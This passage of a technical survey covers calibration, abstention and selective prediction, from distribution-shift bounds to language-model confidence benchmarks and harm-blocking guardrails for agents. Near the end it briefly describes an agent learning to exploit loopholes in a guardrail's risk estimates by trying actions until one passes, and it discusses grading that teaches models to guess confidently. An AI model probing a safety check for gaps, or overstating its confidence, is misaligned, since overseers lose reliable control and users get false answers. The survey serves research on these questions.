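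For policies that don't act at random, the number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the upper limit on both the stopping rate in the training environment and the extra loss in the new one. This number doesn't depend on the number of steps if the total loss over a run is bounded. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would take about 10,000 times as many demonstrations for a task of 100 steps. If the expert's actions are partly random, the number needed is at least on the order of 1/ε³.

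The guarantee covers only losses incurred before the system stops. A car that stops in the middle of a motorway could therefore satisfy it, and nothing limits how often the car stops in the new environment.

### Keeping averages accurate under many shifts

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) uses multicalibration to prepare one predictor for many populations. Unlike PQ learning, the method needs no data from a new population during training, but it covers only covariate shifts whose density ratios are close to a family chosen beforehand.

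Let w(x) again be the density ratio, here between the new population Q and the source population P. Because label probabilities stay the same,

E_Q[Z − p] = E_P[w(x)·(Z − p)].

If training keeps the right side within α of zero for every w in the family, the model's mean confidence is within α of its accuracy in every corresponding population. Kim and colleagues state this result for the average of any outcome, such as the share of patients with a disease. They call a predictor universally adaptable if, in each of these populations, its estimate of that average is nearly as good as one from reweighting the source data for that population.

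This preserves the average over the whole population, but not accuracy on an accepted set. Suppose a model gives half of each scanner's x-rays a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.55, and is right on 75% of each half. Its mean confidence equals its accuracy, 75%, for every mix of old and new scanners. But a threshold of 0.9 accepts only the x-rays with a confidence of 0.95, and the model is right on just 75% of those.

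Kim and colleagues note that their condition is the weaker form of multicalibration, often called multiaccuracy. To protect accepted answers, the weights must also include w(x)·1{p ≥ t}. If the error is at most α for these weights too, then

selective accuracy under Q ≥ t − α/c_Q,

where c_Q is the coverage in the new population. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a theorem for this stronger property, showing that calibration within groups carries over if the weights used in training can approximate the density ratio well. Accuracy for individual inputs is harder still. *HappyMap* (2023) shows that controlling the average squared error under the new distribution takes a richer class of weights, which has to include a good approximation of the true probabilities.

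Multicalibration with the fewest samples no longer requires the randomized predictions mentioned earlier. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) achieves the same rate with a deterministic predictor.

### Outcomes chosen by an adversary

Online calibration doesn't assume that the data come from any distribution. In each of T rounds, a forecaster gives a probability while an adversary chooses the outcome, 0 or 1. Both then see the forecast and the outcome. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past rounds, but not the current forecast. The cumulative calibration error is

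Σ_v |(number of 1s after forecast v) − v × (number of forecasts of v)|,

and dividing it by T gives the ECE over all rounds.

The forecaster has to randomize. If the adversary could predict each forecast, it could set the outcome to 1 whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, and the ECE would be at least 0.5.

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomized forecaster can keep the expected cumulative calibration error over T rounds on the order of T^(2/3) (recounted in Dai and Fishelson, 2026, *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*). A rough calculation explains the exponent. If the forecaster uses N evenly spaced probabilities, rounding contributes an error of about T/N. Chance contributes about √(T/N) at each probability, or √(TN) in total. The two contributions are equal when N is about T^(1/3), which gives a total error of about T^(2/3).

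Nobody improved this exponent for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues lowered it by a small, unspecified amount in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), and Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit figure in October 2026. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) cites a 2021 lower bound by Qiao and Valiant and a higher one by Dagan and colleagues. The table ignores constants.

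| Result | Cumulative error | ECE after a million rounds | Rounds for an ECE of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra, upper bound | T^0.667 | 0.010 | 1,000,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson, upper bound | T^0.663 | 0.0095 | 858,000 |
| Dagan and colleagues, lower bound | T^0.544 | 0.0018 | 24,000 |
| Qiao and Valiant, lower bound | T^0.528 | 0.0015 | 17,000 |

The new upper bounds use the fact that a forecaster can offset past errors with later forecasts. Suppose 1s have followed forecasts of 0.6 more than 60% of the time. If the chance of a 1 in a later round is only 0.5, forecasting 0.6 again reduces the surplus of 1s. Dagan and colleagues model this as a game on a row of cells. One player picks an empty cell, and the other marks it plus or minus for the direction of the error there. The second player may also erase minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to its right. A strategy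 that leaves fewer signs gives a forecaster with a smaller calibration error. Their proof shows that such a forecaster exists but doesn't give an efficient way to compute its forecasts, which *Efficient Sequential Calibration* provides.

A selective classifier can use such a forecaster to predict whether each of its answers will be correct, and answer only when the forecast is at least t. If the cumulative error is E and the classifier answers A times, its accuracy on those answers is at least t − E/A. This is the same bound as t − ECE/c, where c is coverage, and it holds for any sequence of outcomes. With a million rounds, 5% coverage and an ECE of 0.0095, accuracy could be as much as 19 percentage points below t.

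### When abstention removes the feedback

In the game that Dai and Fishelson analyse, the forecaster sees the outcome after every forecast. A selective classifier may not get this feedback when it abstains. For example, a lender that turns away an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. If the classifier's confidence falls below the threshold after a run of mistakes, it gets no new evidence that could raise that confidence again. The answers it does give can still be reliable, but it may stop answering permanently, even after its predictions have improved.

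In a hospital, a radiologist reads the x-rays on which the model abstains, so the hospital gets labels for those, but the answers the model releases may go unchecked. An adversary that can predict when the model will answer can make all those answers wrong without affecting the labels the hospital collects.

The hospital could check a random fraction r of the cases that would otherwise have no label, and weight each one by 1/r. This keeps the estimates right on average but makes them noisier. By the same rough calculation as before, the ECE would be about (rT)^(−1/3) instead of T^(−1/3). Checking 5% of a million cases would give about 0.027 instead of 0.010. The adversary must not know in advance which cases the hospital will check.

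Goldwasser and colleagues point out that earlier work on online selective classification assumes immediate feedback about errors, and that even intervals are impossible to learn in that setting, despite the feedback. An adversary can place each new input in the middle of the region where the label is still uncertain, so the learner has to guess or abstain every time.

### Small malicious changes to an input

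An attacker may alter an image slightly to change the model's confidence without changing the predicted label. This can push wrong answers above the confidence threshold or send human reviewers more correct answers than they can handle. An ordinary robustness test that checks only the label would miss this attack.

In the earlier example with confidences near 0.75, a tiny change in confidence made every accepted answer wrong. Emde and colleagues study certified bounds on how large calibration error can become under any adversarial change up to a given size.

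A certificate of this kind needs a range for each confidence. One way to get it is randomized smoothing, which averages the model's probability for a label over many copies of the input with normally distributed noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the average is p, an attacker who moves the input by a distance of at most r can move the average only within the range

from Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

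where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.95 and r = σ/4, the range is 0.918 to 0.971. The label can't change either, because its probability stays above one half. The price is a large number of model runs per input, and the noise usually lowers accuracy.

Given these ranges, the worst possible Brier score is easy to calculate. The attacker lowers the confidence of every correct prediction as far as possible and raises the confidence of every wrong one as far as possible. The worst binned ECE is harder to find, because predictions in the same bin can offset one another and the attacker can also move them between bins.

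For a single threshold, the worst case is again simple. Count the correct predictions whose lowest possible confidence is at least t, and the wrong ones whose highest possible confidence is at least t. Then

worst selective accuracy = correct count / (correct count + wrong count).

In the table of ten invented predictions, suppose an attacker can move each confidence by up to 0.05. At t = 0.9, three correct predictions are certain to stay above the threshold, and one wrong prediction can also be above it, so selective accuracy can fall from 80% to 75%. Like any accuracy measured on a calibration set, this figure needs a margin for sampling error before it applies to new inputs. It also does not cover larger changes, such as a coloured rectangle pasted over part of the image.

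### Auditing an operator who abstains dishonestly

The operator of a model can also be the adversary, like the dishonest lender described earlier. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* proposes Confidential Guardian, a protocol against such lenders. It combines a calibration audit with verifiable inference, which is cryptographic proof that a result came from a particular model.

The audit and the cryptographic proof are both necessary. Without the proof, the lender could show the auditor an honest model and use another one on customers. A customer who had only the proof would know which model produced the low confidence but not whether it was justified. In a zero-knowledge proof, the lender commits to its model's weights without revealing them and then proves that the audit results came from those weights. The auditor should keep the reference data secret until the lender has committed, so that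 the lender can't prepare the model for those cases.

The auditor should check each confidence level separately. If the lender targets 1% of applicants and reports a confidence of 0.4 for predictions about them that are always right, this adds only 0.006 to the ECE. The gap between confidence and accuracy is easy to see at the 0.4 level itself if few other applicants have that confidence. If predictions at that level were right 40% of the time, ten in a row would be correct only about once in 10,000 times. The auditor needs about 1,000 reference cases to expect ten from the targeted group.

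Grouping loss can hide the targeted group among less accurate predictions with the same confidence. Auditing each group separately would reveal the difference in accuracy, but only if the auditor suspects the right group and has enough reference cases from it.

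## How reliable is abstention in language models and safety checks?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of labels and attach a probability to the choice. A language model writes free text, so its developer first has to decide which number to use as the confidence p and what counts as a correct answer.

### Four ways to get a confidence

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of A, B, C and D can serve directly as confidences. This works less well for free text, because one answer can have many wordings. If a model gives a probability of 0.3 each to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each string looks doubtful, although together they make the answer 90% likely. One way around this is to show the model its own answer and ask whether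 it is correct. If a and b are the raw scores of the tokens "True" and "False", the confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these percentages are often too high.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so low agreement would have exposed the guess. But when they asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. One of these wrong answers must have come up at least five times, and measuring agreement doesn't detect mistakes that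 a model makes consistently.

The fourth method is to train a probe, a small model that predicts from the network's internal activations whether an answer is right. A probe can use information that the written answer leaves out. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), models trained to reason step by step represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't.

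None of these numbers is automatically calibrated, so a developer still has to recalibrate them, or choose a threshold, on labelled questions.

### What counts as a correct answer

The correctness indicator Z also needs a definition. The cheapest is exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it appears on a list of reference answers. Terven and colleagues checked this on 150 responses from their experiments. One person, helped by ChatGPT, judged 104 of them to be correct, and exact matching had marked 40 of those as errors. (They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so it can't be used to estimate the overall error rate of exact matching.)

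Grading errors distort measured calibration. If a grader rejects a tenth of all correct answers, the answers a calibrated model gives with 0.9 confidence will be marked correct only 81% of the time. Using another language model as the grader avoids some of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept wrong answers.

### How well calibrated are current models?

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed the 2,500 difficult questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety. Scale AI asks each model for an answer and a confidence, then reports calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy (Scale AI, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The next table gives results from February 2026, which the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* takes from Scale AI. For comparison, the last column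 shows the calibration error of a model with the same accuracy that always gave 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points | 54 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46 points | 66 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points | 68 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points | 76 points |

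Gemini was the most accurate, but its stated confidences were hardly better calibrated than if it had always claimed 100% confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed 1, so a root-mean-square error of 0.50 means the ECE is at least 0.25. At a threshold of 0.95, the bound t − ECE/c would guarantee at most 70% accuracy, even at full coverage. All four companies have released stronger models since then, so these figures may be out of date.

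Accuracy and calibration don't necessarily improve together. On Scale AI's leaderboard of August 2025, two models had similar accuracy (21.6% and 20.3%) but calibration errors of 72 and 34 points, respectively.

The exam probably exaggerates models' overconfidence. Its makers kept only questions that several leading models had failed, apart from some multiple-choice questions on which the models did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence, and the makers keep only the 200 it gets wrong. Its accuracy on those 200 is zero, so its calibration error is 80 points. The selection of questions must therefore explain part of the calibration errors above 80 points measured at the exam's launch, which Scale AI treats as strong evidence that models make things up. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, so the selection should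 affect their results less.

Errors in the exam's answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because a confident correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. The organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated this finding.

Miscalibration isn't inevitable in language models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, when it had only learned to predict text, and much less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining favors calibration. If the texts to which a model assigns high probability get too much probability in total, scaling those probabilities down lowers the training loss, so training tends to remove the discrepancy. The argument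 covers only one cutoff between high and low probability, so it doesn't prove that the ECE is small.

A well-calibrated pretrained model can still produce many false statements. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A complete system can avoid these errors by abstaining, as in their example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know".

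### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because most tests reward it. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing is always the better choice. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements.

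They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p > t. This is Chow's rule again. (At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, not 2 as printed in the paper.) For example, suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. Under ordinary grading, guessing raises its expected score from 60 to 64. With t = 0.75, guessing lowers it from 60 to −44.

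Experiments support the claim that such rewards encourage guessing. In an earlier phase of their project, Terven and colleagues trained one version of the language model Qwen3-14B with ordinary grading as the reward and another with penalties for mistakes. They scored both with penalties, on a scale where always abstaining earns zero. On TriviaQA, the version trained with penalties scored 0.034 and the other −0.133. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches, the scores were −0.037 and −0.347, respectively. Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

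However, a penalty doesn't make a model's confidence accurate. A model that is 90% confident on questions it gets right half the time will still answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of one point per question. Benchmarks are also only one source of the incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that models trained on these ratings learn to sound sure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignore how serious a mistake is and leave out other ways of expressing uncertainty, such as hedging or asking a question.

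### Questions without an answer

Sometimes a model should abstain however much it knows. If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight, the model can't work out the dose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. Others have no known answer, depend on opinion, may have outdated answers or are unclear about what the user wants. The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting the facts from mathematics and science problems. The collection also contains answerable questions.

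Researchers tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models had, on average, 24% lower abstention recall than the models they were built from. Letting one of them reason at greater length improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its recall stayed the same or fell. Its reasoning often included uncertainty that was missing from its final answer. Instructions that described when to abstain raised recall without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

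The study also gives some evidence about the cause from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Imitating good answers and learning from human preferences mostly improved abstention, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced it. This fits the argument about guessing. On questions with missing information, though, recall had already dropped sharply at the imitation stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained too few such questions, a problem unrelated to grading.

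These results are for models of the GPT-4o and o1 generation, and the 24% figure is based on only two pairs of models. A small language model decided which responses counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it misjudged abstentions and other responses at the same rate, a model with a true recall of 90% would appear to have a recall of about 80%.

Poor recall also limits selective accuracy. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's questions have no answer, and it abstains on 60% of those. Even if it answers every other question correctly, it gives 80 right answers and 8 unfounded ones per 100 questions, so its accuracy on the questions it answers is about 91%. Ordinary test sets contain no unanswerable questions, so a threshold certified on one wouldn't account for these mistakes.

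### Training a separate selector

In their main experiment, published in October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with training a second component, a selector, to decide which of the model's answers to release. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-14B as the selector, using four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and compared it with a filter based on the original model's "True" and "False" scores. They recalibrated both on 500 other TriviaQA questions, then tested them on 2,000 new ones and on 500 questions from NQ-Open. If the confidence were calibrated, the error rate would stay at or below the permitted level.

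| Test | Threshold | Permitted errors | Filter: coverage | Filter: errors | Selector: coverage | Selector: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 35% | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 15% | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 35% | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 15% | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

On TriviaQA, the selector met both targets and made the stricter threshold usable. The filter had released only two answers at that threshold. The improvement came from better ranking, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with the filter's 0.779. Refitting the filter's scores on the selector's training labels, which couldn't change the order of the scores, brought almost no improvement.

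On NQ-Open, the ranking also improved, from 0.648 to 0.787, but the threshold failed on the new questions, as it had on the shifted data in earlier sections, and errors were far above the permitted level. The last row is based on only about 65 answers over three training runs, and exact matching marked some correct answers as wrong. Even after correcting the grades of the answers they had reviewed, Terven and colleagues couldn't show that the selector was better than always abstaining on NQ-Open.

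Training the model itself to abstain gave inconclusive results, although it took almost 24 hours of computing, compared with less than two for the selector. The reward may partly explain the results. It was 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a mistake and zero for an abstention, and the method compared each sampled response with the others in its group. If every response in a group is an answer, raising t lowers all the rewards equally, and the comparison cancels the change. The model can therefore learn the penalty for a mistake from these comparisons only if some of its responses are abstentions.

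### Asking a person to confirm part of the evidence

When a system abstains, a person usually has to do the whole task. Joren and colleagues designed a conceptual safeguard that reduces this work. One set of models estimates the probability that an image shows certain concepts, such as irregular blood vessels in a skin lesion, and another model predicts the diagnosis from those concepts. If the prediction is too uncertain, a person checks whether one or more of the concepts are present, and the system recalculates the diagnosis.

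Suppose irregular vessels are 60% likely, and the probability of melanoma is 95% with them and 10% without. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61%, so the system abstains at a threshold of 0.9. Once a person has checked the vessels, the probability is either 95% or 10%, and the system can answer in both cases. To choose which concept to check, the method calculates

q(1 − q)(f₁ − f₀)²,

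where q is the probability that the concept is present, and f₁ and f₀ are the predicted probabilities of melanoma with and without it. This is 0.173 for the vessels. If q were 0.99, it would be only 0.007, because a check would probably reveal nothing new.

The next table shows coverage at a threshold of 0.9. People could confirm concepts within a budget of 20%. The random checks used a simpler system that treats each concept as definitely present or absent.

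| Task | Safeguard without checks | Simpler system, random checks | Safeguard, chosen checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 87.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Flycatchers | 36.5% | 46.2% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 14.3% | 8.6% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 36.6% | 15.9% | 39.0% |

The gains were large for flycatchers and melanoma but small for skin cancer, where the safeguard answered nothing at a threshold of 0.95 even with checks. The melanoma percentages come from only 70 test images. The safeguard answered 37 of them at a threshold of 0.95, and even if all 37 answers were right, the binomial upper bound on the error rate would be 7.8%.

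The accuracy guarantee requires both kinds of model to be calibrated and trained separately. The concepts must capture everything in the image that is relevant to the diagnosis and be independent of one another given the image, and people must confirm them without error. Independence is probably the hardest condition to satisfy. For example, if two signs always appear together and each has a 50% chance of being present, the chance of seeing both is also 50%, but the safeguard multiplies the two probabilities and gets 25%. If the disease occurs only when both signs are present, the safeguard's estimate of its probability is half what it should be.

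### Blocking actions by their estimated harm

An AI system that acts in the world needs a check on its actions as well as its answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is above a limit. If these estimates are calibrated, then by the threshold theorem the average probability of harm among permitted actions is at most the limit. But the estimates depend on a theory of how the world works, and the correct theory is unknown.

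Their solution is to consider several theories and use the most pessimistic plausible one. The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. The theorem then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

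true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept,

for every action at every time, provided that α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory). The data need not be independent.

The proof works because evidence is unlikely to count heavily against the true theory. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the posterior stays above that level, it also stays above α, so the guardrail keeps the theory.

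Here is an invented example with three theories.

| Theory | Current probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 80% |

The average probability of harm is about 1.1%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would permit the action if it used the average. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B, whose worst estimate is 2%, so it also permits the action. With α = 0.005, it keeps C as well and blocks the action.

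In the experiment, a simulated agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent, but it blocked almost everything when α was close to 0. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, where the guardrail is extremely cautious.

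The risk limit for each action must also be much lower than the acceptable risk for a whole task. If every action has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm within 25 actions is 93%. To keep that chance below 1%, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.04%.

The bound doesn't require calibration, but its other conditions are hard to meet. The true theory must be on the list with a prior probability above zero, and the guardrail must calculate the updated probabilities correctly. In practice a neural network would estimate these probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of its errors as an open problem. They are especially concerned that the agent might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimates. An agent that tries many actions until one passes will tend to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

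### Rare, severe failures

Rare disasters barely change average calibration error. Suppose a guardrail assigns zero probability of harm to every action it permits, but for one permitted action in 10,000 the true probability is 1%. The ECE is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, which looks excellent, but a system that takes a million permitted actions a day causes harm about once a day. The cutoff error is equally small. With 10,000 examples, even the tighter margin for estimating it above a threshold was 0.03, or 30,000 times as large.

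Counting failures directly takes a huge number of trials. If the true failure rate is one in a million, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3.0 million.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per million trials takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. If a person needs a minute to check each trial, three million checks take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A system that fails on average once in ten million trials still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million.

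As with any certificate, the trials must be independent and resemble real use. The average failure rate is irrelevant against an attacker who searches for an input that causes a failure. If the developer changes the model, the old trials do not certify the new version.

Combining two safeguards can help. If each misses one harmful action in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a million. About 3,000 harmful test cases without a miss would be enough to certify each safeguard's rate. But safeguards built from similar models could easily miss the same unusual actions, and testing directly for actions that both miss, at this level, would again take millions of trials.

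### The cost of abstaining

A system can do harm by not answering. A patient with chest pain who gets no answer from a chatbot may wait too long to call an ambulance. *Knowing When Not to Answer*, which tests abstention in checking scientific claims, sets no penalty for abstaining. With no other constraint, the best policy would be to always abstain, since a system that never answers makes no mistakes, so the paper also requires a minimum coverage. By Chow's rule, if abstaining does 60% as much harm as a wrong answer, the system should answer whenever it is more than 40% likely to be right.

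The same problem affects AI systems that supervise other AI systems. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether an overseer can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret. An overseer that blocked everything would usually have large regret. One that abstains on hard cases may get less training data about them, like the lender in the earlier example.

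Bounding average regret would not be enough for the most dangerous decisions. The agenda notes that such a bound still allows single errors, and in some settings one error could cause large-scale harm. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on the question about abstention.
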